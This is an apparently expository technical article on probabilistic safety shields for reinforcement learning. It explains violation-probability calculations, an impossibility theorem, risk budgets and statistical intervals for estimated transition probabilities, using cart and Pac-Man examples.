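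A longer horizon can raise a label but never lower it, so one way to check a chosen horizon is to double it and see which labels go up. If many do, the original horizon was too short. If none do, it is probably long enough, although the check would still miss a hazard beyond the doubled horizon.

To save time, the team calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if they were independent, which may also have contributed to the encirclements. For example, risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28. But they calculated each risk assuming that the player makes the best possible escape from that one ghost. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the player can escape either ghost by running towards the other, so both separate risks can be close to 0 even though capture is almost certain.

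### How large a model can be

The shortcuts were necessary because even 10¹² states are too many to handle at once. Every moving object multiplies the number of states. In a maze with 100 positions, a player and one ghost have 10,000 arrangements, and a player and four ghosts have 10 billion. Jansen and colleagues ran a separate calculation for each decision, covering only the states reachable within ten steps and ignoring ghosts too far away to matter. Individual calculations involved about a million states. The largest maze required 269,426 calculations, which took about six hours on one processor core, compared with about ten minutes for the smallest maze. The calculations are independent, so several cores can share the work.

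Calculating violation probabilities is fast for smaller models. Heck and colleagues calculated the lowest achievable probabilities for a drone model with 87,000 states in less than a second. For large models, another option is to calculate risks while the machine is running. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this for the decisions the machine is about to face, which saves computation on situations that never arise.

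### Present practice

Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit, published in June 2026, uses the same recursion but replaces the relative rule with an absolute threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. The threshold turns the stored risks into a yes-or-no mask for training. The toolkit generates the model automatically for its own grid worlds.

The experiment on the slippery grid with lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on a slippery tile, used an infinite horizon. Some actions still count as safe over that horizon because a run ends at the goal, which the agent can reach while keeping well away from the lava. On another grid, an opponent patrolled a fixed route, but in the model it could move adversarially. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and the number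 of captures rose steadily throughout training. Both results are averages over five training runs.

Outside these grids, users have to supply the model themselves. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, did this for simulated valet parking, with one model for the car and another for the pedestrian. Users also have to write a function that converts what the machine observes into a state of the model, for example by rounding a measured position to the nearest grid cell. This function needs testing too, because if the cart's position reading is a metre off, the shield may look up a correct label for the wrong place.

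## Keeping the risk of a whole run below a limit

Both of the cart's ledges pass a threshold of 10%, but a cart that takes both has a 14.5% chance of falling, which is more than the operator accepts for a run. The excess grows on longer routes. If a route has ten crossings, each with a 10% ledge and a risk-free detour, every ledge passes the threshold, but a cart that takes them all has a 65% chance of falling. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes the same weakness in its own shield, which also applies a threshold without accounting for earlier risks. A run can still reach a state where the shield's guarantee doesn't hold.

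A crude remedy is to divide the limit by the number of decisions. A threshold of 1% at each of ten crossings keeps the total risk below 10%, as long as every crossing has a risk-free detour. For the cart, the threshold would be 5%. That threshold blocks the ledge at B even after a detour at A, although the risk of that run would be exactly 10%.

### Remembering the route

Whether the cart may take the ledge at B depends on how it got there. Taking that ledge brings the run's risk to 10% after the detour and to 14.5% after the first ledge. The MDP has only one state for crossing B, so a fixed yes-or-no label for the ledge there can't be right in both cases. A modeller can solve this by recording in the state whether the cart took the first ledge. The shield then allows the second ledge only after a detour. If the controller never chooses at random, this shield is ideal, because it changes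 only the policy that takes both ledges.

Reinforcement learning often produces controllers that choose at random, and for these a record of the route isn't enough. For example, a controller might take the ledge at A half the time. Some runs then reach B by the ledge and others by the detour, and the controller can treat the two groups differently.

| At B after the ledge | At B after the detour | Probability of a fall per run |
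|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Detour | 0.0725 |
| Detour | Ledge | 0.075 |
| Ledge | Ledge | 0.1225 |

The policies in the first two rows stay within the 10% limit, so a maximally permissive shield must leave both unchanged. To do so, it has to allow the ledge at B both after the first ledge and after the detour. But then it also allows the policy in the last row, which exceeds the limit. The shield observes only one run at a time, and a single run doesn't show what the controller would have done if the cart had reached B by the other route.

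### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues proved in May 2026 that this difficulty has no general solution. A shield is safe if it keeps every controller within the limit. They showed that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has no shield that is both safe and maximally permissive.

Their proof needs only five states. If the system is a cart, the states are a depot, an east gate, a west gate, "delivered" and "fallen". From the depot, the cart goes to each gate with probability 0.5. At each gate, it can take a safe road or a broken bridge from which it is certain to fall. The operator accepts up to a 50% chance of a fall, so a controller may take the bridge at one gate but not at both.

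Suppose some shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and that it is connected to a controller that takes the bridge at both gates. Without the shield, the cart would always fall, so the shield must change the choice at one or both gates.

- If the shield changes the choice at the east gate, it also does so for a controller that takes the bridge only there. Up to that moment the two controllers have behaved identically, so the shield has the same information about both. But a controller that takes only the east bridge has a risk of exactly 50%, and a maximally permissive shield would have left it alone.
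- If the shield doesn't change the choice at the east gate, it has to change the one at the west gate. It then also interferes with a controller that takes only the west bridge, whose risk is 50% as well.

Both cases contradict the assumption. The argument also covers shields that remember the entire history and shields that answer with random choices.

Changing the first step adapts the example to other limits. For a limit of 10%, the cart could fall immediately with probability 5%, reach each gate with probability 5%, and otherwise arrive safely. Crossing one bridge then brings the risk to 10%, and crossing both brings it to 15%.

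When the limit is between 0 and 1, the branches share the allowed risk, and a shield in one branch has no information about how much of it the controller would use in the others. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is 0, because then no branch may carry any risk, whatever happens in the others.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore needs an assumption about the branches it can't observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the controller takes the safest actions in all of them. It keeps a running total, called the incurred risk, of how far the observed choices have raised the run's violation probability above the lowest achievable value:

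incurred risk = the sum, over all steps k so far, of P(hₖ) × (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ))

P(hₖ) is the probability of reaching step k along the observed path. V and Q, from the earlier recursion, are the lowest achievable violation probabilities before and after the controller chooses dₖ. If dₖ is random, Q is the average over its actions. The shield allows a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most the limit minus the lowest achievable violation probability at the start.

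For the cart with riskless detours, V is 0 at both crossings, so the total may rise to 0.10. Taking the ledge at A adds 0.05. The cart reaches B with probability 0.95, so taking the ledge there would add 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and bring the total to 0.145, so the shield makes the cart take the detour there. If the cart takes the detour at A instead, the total is still 0 at B, and taking the ledge there raises it to exactly 0.10, which the shield allows.

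The optimistic shield leaves every policy within the limit unchanged, so by the theorem it can't always be safe. For the controller that takes the first ledge half the time, taking the second ledge brings the total to 0.0725 if the cart came by the first ledge and to 0.075 if it came by the detour. The shield allows both, but the true risk is 12.25%. At the two gates, either bridge brings the total to 0.5, which is within the limit, so a controller that takes the bridge at both gates passes the shield and always falls. The shield guarantees only that the choices in any one run could have come from some policy within the limit.

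The pessimistic shield assumes that the controller takes the most dangerous action in every unobserved branch. It adds up how much the controller's choices reduce the risk compared with the most dangerous ones available, and allows a choice only if the total reduction is at least the gap between the worst possible risk and the limit. For the cart, the worst possible risk is 0.145, which is 0.045 above the limit of 0.10. Taking the ledge at A does not reduce this risk, so the shield blocks it. Taking the detour reduces it to 0.10, so the shield then allows the ledge at B.

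The pessimistic shield keeps every controller within the limit, but it blocks a lot. It never allows "ledge at A, detour at B", which has a risk of only 5%, and it blocks the bridges at both gates.

The two shields can disagree on the first choice. In the earlier three-stage example, where the safest policy has a risk of 0.1 and the most dangerous one 0.271, Heck and colleagues set the limit at 0.2. The controller first chooses with equal probability between a risky action, which would raise the lowest achievable risk to 0.19, and a safe one, which would leave it at 0.10. The incurred risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.045. The optimistic shield allows this choice because 0.10 is available. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the saving is only 0.0405 and the shield requires 0.071.

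### Saturated shields

At the two gates, blocking both bridges is stricter than necessary, since a shield could safely allow one of them. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. One saturated shield allows the east bridge and blocks the west one, and another does the reverse. A third allows the east bridge with a probability of at most 0.3 and the west bridge with a probability of at most 0.7, which gives a total risk of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5.

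There are infinitely many such divisions, and each allows some policies that the others block. Safety alone is no reason to prefer one. If the east bridge saves an hour and the west bridge saves a minute, the operator will want to use the whole allowance on the east bridge, but the shield's safety model contains no information about time.

A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but the proof doesn't give a way to find one. Heck and colleagues build shields step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the controller's past choices, each recorded with the history that led to it. They allow a logged choice if the highest risk any controller could then reach stays within the limit. As the log grows, the result approaches a saturated shield, though it may never become one. The order of the log matters because an early, useless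 choice can use up the risk allowance needed for a useful later one.

This offline construction needs a log recorded before the shield goes into service. An online version starts with no data and updates the shield after each run. If the cart's controller always selected the ledge, the online version would work as follows.

1. In the first run, the shield allows only detours and overrules the controller at both crossings.
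2. After that run, it adds the ledge at A, which makes the worst case 5%. It also adds the ledge at B for carts that took the detour at A, which makes the worst case 10%.
3. In the second run, the cart takes the ledge at A, asks for the ledge at B and has to take the detour. Adding this choice would raise the worst case to 14.5%, so the shield never allows it.

Updating during a run would be faster but isn't safe. If a cart reached the east gate, the update would immediately add the east bridge, because the worst-case risk for the whole run would be only 50%. If chance sent the cart to the west gate instead, the update would add the west bridge for the same reason. Each update is correct on its own, but with this rule the cart falls whichever gate it reaches.

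### Testing the history-based shields

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the corridor, drone and battery tasks, where the relative and additive rules had done badly. The table shows two cases with a controller trained only for reward. The limit is 1% in the battery task, which they call power management, and 10% in the corridor. "Allowed" is the share of the controller's choices that the shield left unchanged, and "classical" is the shield that allows only the safest actions.

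| Shield | Power management: violations | Allowed | Corridor: violations | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Optimistic | 16.5% | 100% | 10.1% | 20.9% |
| Classical | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 76.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Online | 1.0% | 79.0% | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Offline | 1.0% | 79.2% | 10.0% | 20.2% |

In the corridor, the online shield allowed ten times as many choices as the classical one and used all of the accepted risk. In power management, it allowed only two percentage points more, because the classical shield already allowed most choices and a 1% limit leaves little risk to use. With a 5% limit, the online shield allowed 83.9% of choices.

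The optimistic shield's result in power management looks better than it is. The shield allowed every choice, so the controller must have behaved as it does without a shield, with a violation probability of 47.9%. The reported figure is probably lower because the team simulated this shield in runs of 50 steps, which end before many violations would have happened, whereas they calculated the additive shield's figure from the model. The online shield's 1.0% also comes from simulation, but the calculated figure for the offline shield confirms it.

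Some controllers did worse under the new shields than under the additive rule. A cautious drone controller had a violation probability of 1.4% without any shield, so a shield with a 20% limit did not need to block anything. The additive shield blocked none of its choices, but the online shield blocked 19%. For a drone that moved at random, the online shield allowed no more than the classical one even after a million steps. This is probably because a random controller rarely repeats a history, and the shield learns only about histories that have already occurred.

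Ignoring the history makes learning faster because every visit to a state counts towards the same entry. Heck and colleagues tested a memoryless shield of this kind. It was as permissive as the other versions in power management, but no better than the classical shield in the corridor with a 10% limit. On the cart, a memoryless shield could allow either ledge but not both, so it would have to block one of them on every route.

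The history-based shields are fast enough for many machines. The online shield handled at least 700 choices per second in 50-step runs and needed less than 500 MB of memory. The checks take longer in longer runs. On the smaller drone task, the rate fell from 2,200 choices per second in 10-step runs to 300 in 200-step runs.

### Risk budgets

A shield can track a risk budget instead of storing histories. The budget is the probability of violation that the run may still incur. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds this budget to the state. The budget starts at the limit. At each step, the controller chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and proposes a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal under two conditions.

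- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget.
- No next budget is below the lowest achievable violation probability in that state.

An unsafe state must have a budget of 1, because the violation has already happened. The average budget over all possible runs starts at the limit and never rises. Since every run that has ended in an accident has a budget of 1 and no run has a budget below 0, the share of runs with an accident can't exceed the limit.

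The cart starts with a budget of 0.10. If it takes the ledge at A, the 5% of runs that end in a fall need a budget of 1 each, which uses up 0.05. The 95% of runs that reach B share the remaining 0.05, so each gets 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526. The ledge at B has a risk of 0.10, so the cart may take it with a probability of at most 0.0526 / 0.10 = 52.6%. The total risk is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.526 × 0.10 = 0.10, which is the limit. If the cart takes the detour at A, it keeps its full budget and may always take the ledge at B.

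Budgets in the logs can rise as well as fall. At the two gates, a controller can propose a budget of 1 for the east and 0 for the west, and in half the runs the budget then rises from 0.5 to 1. The limit applies to the risk of a run calculated at its start. A cart that survives the first ledge and goes on to the second still has a 10% chance of falling there. The 52.6% determines only how many carts may try the second ledge.

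Because no budget can fall below the lowest achievable risk, the controller always has a permitted action. An absolute threshold doesn't ensure this. In the storm at crossing B, for example, even the detour had a risk of 0.15. Suppose the model includes a 20% chance of such a storm. The budget for crossing B in a storm must then be at least 0.15, so the controller has to reserve 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the total. After a detour at A, this leaves 0.07 for the 80% of runs with good weather, or 0.07 / 0.8 = 0.0875 per run, so the cart may take the ledge at B in good weather at most 87.5% of the time. After the ledge at A, this limit drops to 28.3%.

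The floors have to be computed with an algorithm that never underestimates them, such as interval iteration, because a floor that is too low could leave a run with a budget that no action can meet. The method also assumes that the safety-relevant probabilities are known, whereas *ProSh* (2025) uses risk budgets without a known model.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on a data-streaming task, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every environment, during and after training. In Pac-Man, the limit was 1% for a game of up to 1,000 steps against one ghost.

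CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two established algorithms that treat safety as a cost, also seemed to learn to respect the limits, but they earned less reward than the shielded agent in every environment. The budgets slowed learning, because the agent has to distinguish more states and learn which budgets to propose. The delay was longest on two grids where the direct route to the goal led past lava. The unshielded agent learned the direct route at once, while the shielded agent had to find a safer way across or around the lava.

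### Two theorems that seem to conflict

In June 2026, a month after the impossibility theorem, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gave a proof that a shield with risk budgets is sound (it admits only policies that stay within the limit) and optimal (it admits all of them). This sounds like the combination that Heck and colleagues had ruled out.

Both theorems are correct, because they require different things of the controller. In Heck and colleagues' setting, the controller submits only its choice of action. Under a budget shield, the controller must also declare how much risk each branch will get before the run randomly takes one of them. At the depot, the cart must divide its budget of 0.5 between the two gates.

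| Controller's plan | Budget needed, east | Budget needed, west | Average | Shield at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge in the east only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Accepts |
| Bridge in the west only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Accepts |
| Either bridge half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accepts |
| Both bridges always | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rejects |

The impossibility proof relied on the shield having the same information at the east gate about a controller that takes one bridge and a controller that takes both. This no longer holds with declared budgets. A controller that would take only the east bridge reaches the east gate with a budget of 1, which it could get only by giving up the west bridge. If a controller would take both bridges, the shield stops it at the depot, before it reaches either gate.

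The same thing happens with the cart when the controller takes the first ledge half the time. In the June version, the budget can depend on the action as well as the next state, so carts that reach B by the ledge can have a different budget from those that take the detour. To take the second ledge, at B, only after the first, the controller declares 0.10 for carts that came by the ledge and 0 for the others. The average, including the falls at A, is 0.0725, and the shield accepts. To take the second ledge in both cases, the controller would have to declare 0.10 for both groups, which would raise the average to 0.1225, and the shield would refuse at crossing A.

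The proof of optimality applies the same idea to any policy within the limit. In each branch, the controller declares the policy's own violation probability from that point on. These probabilities average to the policy's current violation probability, so each step's declarations are consistent with the previous one, and the initial declaration is at most the limit.

The result is exact only if the floors are exact. If they are slightly too high, the shield may have to replace the policy with a safe one in a small share of runs. Suppose the floors are up to 0.001 too high, the limit is 0.10, and the floor at the start is 0.001 instead of 0. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* then bounds this share at 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.10 − 0.001) = 1%, so the shield admits a policy that behaves like the original in at least 99% of runs.

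"Admissible" is also a weaker guarantee than it may sound, because a policy gets through only with suitable declarations. If a controller tries to take the east bridge but declares 0.5 for each gate, the shield lets it take that bridge at most half the time. Fixing the declaration for every controller, say at 0.3 for the east and 0.7 for the west, turns the budget shield into one of the saturated shields described above. A saturated shield therefore divides the risk in a fixed way, while a budget shield lets the controller put the risk where it yields the most reward.

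An agent trained with budgets learns to make the declarations along with its other choices. A finished controller from a supplier doesn't make any, so someone would have to calculate its violation probability in every branch, using the usual recursion with the controller's own choices in place of the safest ones. This calculation also gives the risk of the whole run. If that risk is within the limit and the model is accurate, the controller doesn't need a shield. If the risk is above the limit, the shield will have to change some of the controller's actions, whatever is declared. Budgets are therefore most useful when the operator can train the controller with them. For a finished controller that can't be analysed, the online shield is the better choice because it needs only the controller's proposed actions.

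## Labels from transition counts

All the labels so far rest on given figures, such as the 5% chance of a fall at the cart's first ledge. In practice, somebody has to estimate these figures. If the system has finitely many states, an engineer can take each action many times and count how often it leads to each state. But the counts come from a sample, so a label based on them can be wrong even if the engineer makes no mistakes.

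### Two records of the same ledge

Suppose one operator has recorded 1 fall in 20 passes over the ledge at A, and another has recorded 10 falls in 200. Both want to allow the ledge if the risk of falling is at most 10%. Dividing falls by passes gives 5% for each record, so a shield that relies on this figure would allow the ledge in both cases. The figure is a point estimate, a single best guess with no margin for error.

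A confidence interval supplies the margin. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard choice for counts, runs from 0.1% to 24.9% for the short record and from 2.4% to 9.0% for the long one. The upper limit is the fall probability at which as few falls as were observed, or fewer, would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the probability at which as many or more would be equally rare. Intervals built this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. A cautious label uses the upper limit, so it blocks the ledge on the short record and allows it on the long one.

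Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval, with the same margin on both sides of the observed rate:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of passes and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value, set to 0.05. For 200 passes the margin is 9.6 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at 14.6%, so the cautious label still blocks the ledge. The margin depends only on the number of passes, so it has to be wide enough for an event that happens half the time, which varies most from sample to sample. Rare events vary less, and the Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for this. At an observed rate of 5%, it needs about 160 passes to bring the upper limit below 10%, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 738.

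*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) found that programs for analysing unknown MDPs nearly always used Hoeffding's inequality. Better confidence intervals, together with some use of the model's structure, reduced the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude with almost no extra computation.

A Bayesian label starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each fall probability is before the first pass. With a uniform prior, under which all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, the average fall probability given the data is (falls + 1) / (passes + 2).

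| Label | 1 fall in 20 | 10 falls in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 5% | 5% |
| Bayesian average, uniform prior | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, 95% | 0.1–24.9% | 2.4–9.0% |
| Hoeffding interval, 95% | 0–35.4% | 0–14.6% |
| Bayesian probability that the risk exceeds 10% | 36% | 0.8% |

Both Bayesian averages are below 10%, so a shield that stores only the average would allow the ledge on either record. The average doesn't show how likely the ledge is to be more dangerous than the operator accepts. After 20 passes, that chance is still 36% (last row).

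Given the prior, 9.1% is the right figure for a single further pass. It can mislead for a fleet that will use the ledge every day, because uncertainty about the true risk doesn't average out over many passes. If the true risk is 20%, every cart faces 20% on every pass. The two counts are therefore worth storing with the label, since anyone can recalculate all five rows from them.

### The worst case over a model

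An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. It is one kind of robust MDP, in which every state-action pair has a set of possible distributions over next states. The set can also take other forms, such as all distributions within a given total distance of the observed frequencies.

To label a state-action pair in a robust MDP, we use the earlier recursion and change only the line for Q:

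Q(s, a, k) = the largest value, over all distributions P in the set for (s, a), of the sum of P(s′) × V(s′, k − 1)

The controller still picks the safest action, but an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities. The opponent can't simply set the probability of every dangerous outcome to its upper bound, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the cart can also take a gravel ramp, where it can fall, slide into a muddy yard where the remaining risk is 20%, or arrive safely.

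| Next state | Remaining risk | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 1 | 2–9% | 9% | 2% |
| Muddy yard | 0.20 | 10–30% | 26% | 13% |
| Delivered | 0 | 65–85% | 65% | 85% |

The worst case gives each of the three outcomes its lower bound, for a total of 77%, and then distributes the remaining 23% starting with the most dangerous outcome. "Fallen" gets 7 points, which brings it to its upper bound, and the yard gets the other 16. The label is 0.09 + 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.142. Distributing the remainder in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.02 + 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.046. With a threshold of 10%, a cautious shield blocks the ramp and an optimistic one allows it.

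*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets the opponent choose new probabilities at every step, based on everything that has happened so far. A real ramp has one fixed set of probabilities, so this freedom can make the label too high but never too low, provided the true probabilities lie inside the intervals.

That condition becomes harder to meet as the model grows. If each of 1,000 intervals has a 5% chance of missing its true value, as many as 50 may be wrong on average. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error chances, whether or not the errors are related. To have 95% confidence in all 1,000 intervals together, an engineer can allow each one a 0.005% chance of error.

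Dividing the error chance among the transitions widens each interval. For the record of 10 falls in 200, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit rises from 9.0% to 14.2%, and the cautious label blocks the ledge again. If the cart's two ledges are the only unknowns, each gets an error chance of 2.5% and the limit rises only to 9.6%. The number of passes needed per pair grows much more slowly than the number of transitions. With Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the same margin for 1,000 transitions takes 2.9 times as many passes per pair as for one.

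### Transitions that never occurred

Suppose the cart has taken the detour at A 200 times without an accident. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the risk is 1.8%, and no amount of further data will bring it to 0. The label can still be 0 if the operator knows that the detour can't lead to a fall. Knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, is called knowing the graph of the MDP.

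Without the graph, rare transitions can spoil any guarantee over an infinite horizon. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all, and 0 if it has none. No finite run of tails is enough to tell which case holds. Likewise, if a machine keeps repeating an action, no finite record without a hazard can show that the hazard will never occur.

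An engineer without the graph usually assumes a minimum probability, say 1%, for every transition that exists. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 99%, any other next state would have a probability below 1%, so the assumption rules it out. Reaching this point with 95% confidence takes 368 uneventful detours, or 3,688 if the assumed minimum is 0.1%. The assumption has to come from knowledge of the machine, because the data can't confirm it. If a hazard has a probability of 0.5%, an engineer who assumed 1% may delete it from the model and label the detour as riskless.

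An unknown graph also increases the number of intervals that share the error allowance. On a grid of 225 squares with five actions, where each move can end in at most five squares, a known graph has at most 5,625 transitions. If the graph is unknown, any square could follow any other, and the count rises to 253,125.

### Looking at the data more than once

An operator might recalculate the interval after every pass and open the ledge as soon as the upper limit drops below 10%. The interval then no longer has a 95% chance of being right, because that figure assumes the operator fixed the number of passes in advance. Here the data determine when to stop, and a lucky streak can make the operator stop too early. Kueffner and colleagues show that if someone keeps recalculating such intervals forever, at least one will almost certainly miss the true value. They found this mistake in most of the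 earlier methods that alternate between sampling an MDP and calculating intervals, and it invalidates those methods' correctness proofs.

One remedy is to divide the error allowance among the looks, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This is correct but uses more samples than necessary, because it treats each look as a new experiment although most of the data are the same. Confidence sequences avoid this problem. They are series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value, however long the series gets. Using confidence sequences and a more selective way of sampling, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

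### Two different probabilities in one guarantee

A label such as "at most 9.0%, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The 9.0% is an upper limit on the probability that the cart falls, and the 95% is how often intervals built this way contain the true probability. Raising the confidence to 99% raises the upper limit to 10.4%, and the cautious label then blocks a ledge that it allowed before, although neither the ledge nor the record has changed.

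If the true risk is 9%, about nine carts in 100 fall at unpredictable times, whereas if the interval is wrong, every cart in the fleet uses the same wrong label until someone notices.

The main theorem in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* separates confidence in the model from the threshold on violation probability. With at least the chosen confidence, every action the shield allows leaves the controller able to keep the violation probability within the threshold. The experiments used 90% confidence throughout, with a threshold of 20% on three tasks and 1% on Pac-Man. The Pac-Man threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the guarantee may not hold for up to one dataset in ten.

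### Point estimates against intervals

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared point estimates with intervals using four shields based on risk budgets. One shield used the true probabilities as a reference, and another used point estimates. The other two used Clopper–Pearson intervals with 95% confidence in the whole model, one with a known graph and one with only a known minimum probability.

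The six tasks were two versions each of a data-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The team sampled every state-action pair between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator and then trained agents under each shield. The safety model for Pac-Man again left out the items to collect and had 4,624 states.

With small and moderate samples, the shield based on point estimates often missed the required safety level, although its agents earned high rewards. The interval shields met that level wherever the team could build them. On the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy met the level in the worst case, so the team had no shield to test. The interval shield built without a known graph also needed a minimum number of samples to rule out unseen transitions. With more samples, rewards under the interval shields rose towards those under the reference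 shield.

These safety measurements are coarse, because each evaluation consisted of only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Fifteen episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of up to 21.8%, and 45 with up to 7.9%, while the limit in ordinary Pac-Man was 5%. The claim that the interval shields are safe therefore depends on the theorem and its assumptions. The experiments are consistent with that claim but too small to establish it. They are better evidence against point estimates, because a few episodes can reveal a bad shield. If the true risk were 5%, four or more violations in 15 episodes would happen only about 0.5% of the time.

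Counting transitions also takes a lot of data. On a grid of 225 squares with five actions, 20,000 samples per square-action pair come to 22.5 million. A simulator can supply them and can start each trial in whatever state the engineer needs. On a real ledge with a 5% risk of falling, even the record of 200 passes would involve about ten falls.

### Using an existing log

Anyone with a log of past runs can build the intervals from it without causing new accidents. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a shield to methods that use such a log to look for a better policy than the one that produced it. These methods either return to the old policy where data are scarce or penalize uncertain actions. Neither precaution limits the probability of an accident, and returning to the old policy helps only if that policy was safe.

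The shield assumes a known graph and uses Hoeffding intervals. It removes actions from both the old and new policies if their worst-case violation probability is too high. The team tested two improvement methods with and without the shield on four tasks, each 1,000 times, and reported the average result and the average of the worst ten runs.

The shielded methods did better on small datasets, and the gap was larger in the worst runs. On a Pac-Man task with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, shielded agents trained on little data often failed to reach the goal but avoided the holes, while unshielded agents failed to reach the goal and also fell in. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally.

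Two things weaken this as evidence about the guarantee. First, the study judged safety by the reward. Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so a negative average proves that a policy can reach an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average may reach one too. Second, the theorem requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold. In a small log, some state-action pairs never occur, and their intervals cover almost everything from 0 to 1. The condition must often fail with such logs, and the shield then allows the actions closest to the threshold. The gains on small datasets may come more from this ranking of actions than from the guarantee.

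As the log grows, the intervals shrink and the worst-case risks fall, so actions that were above a fixed threshold drop below it. On some tasks, the shielded version of the old policy therefore got worse with more data. An operator who chose a threshold of 20% because it worked well with wide intervals should recheck it once the intervals narrow.

### When the shield stops the data

Unlike a fixed log, the data from a machine in operation keeps growing, and the shield affects which data is added. After 1 fall in 20 passes, the cautious label for the ledge is 24.9%, so the shield blocks the ledge. The cart then makes no more passes, so the interval never narrows and the ledge stays blocked, even if its true risk is 5%.

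An optimistic label uses the lower limit instead. At 0.1%, this label permits the ledge, so the cart keeps collecting data and the label gradually approaches the true value. This works well if the ledge is as safe as hoped. If the true risk is 20%, the label typically stays below the 10% threshold until the cart has fallen about 10 times in 50 passes.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares both readings in a system that learns the policy, the model and the shield together. The graph is known, and the program recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. To keep collecting data on blocked actions, the agent takes a random action 5% of the time, which may be one the shield forbids, so the shield does not fully prevent forbidden actions during training. On the cart, the agent would try a blocked ledge on about 2.5% of its visits to the crossing,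 so it would need about 8,000 visits to record 200 passes.

The study used three estimators, which would treat the ledge quite differently.

- The first is a point estimate with a prior, which adds nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome. After 1 fall in 20 passes it gives (1 + 9) / (20 + 18) = 26%, and after 10 in 200 it gives 8.7%.
- The second is a Hoeffding interval with the error allowance divided among all transitions.
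- The third, linearly updating intervals, starts with a wide interval and moves both ends towards the observed rate as data arrive. If it starts from nearly 0 to 1 with the study's default settings, it gives 3.3–36.7% after the short record and 4.8–9.5% after the long one.

Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that linearly updating intervals come with no statistical guarantee. Over n passes, their width shrinks as 1/n, while the error of an observed rate shrinks only as 1/√n. After 100 falls in 2,000 passes, the interval would be 5.0–5.5%. If the true risk were 5%, intervals this narrow would contain it only about a third of the time. A Clopper–Pearson interval for the same record runs from about 4.1% to 6.0%.

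The Hoeffding version has a weaker guarantee here than its formula suggests, because the method divides the error allowance among the transitions but not among the successive updates. Kueffner and colleagues describe this mistake.

The team ran 21 configurations 100 times each on five simulated tasks. On most tasks, agents trained with the default shield, which uses cautious linearly updating intervals, committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield had the true probabilities. Unshielded agents were generally less safe, despite a heavy penalty for accidents. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small hazard at each of 100 steps, which adds up to a 40.1% chance of an accident. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the shield kept agents off the rewarding road, but with a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, they took it every time.

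Cautious estimates did not always produce safer policies. In a task where an aircraft must keep its distance from another plane, the final policy had an 8.3% chance of a violation, above the 5% threshold. The agent had found a mediocre route early and flown it often, so the intervals along that route were narrow. A safer route would have looked worse because the agent had hardly tried it, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar one. Optimistic shields gave the agent more freedom to find alternatives.

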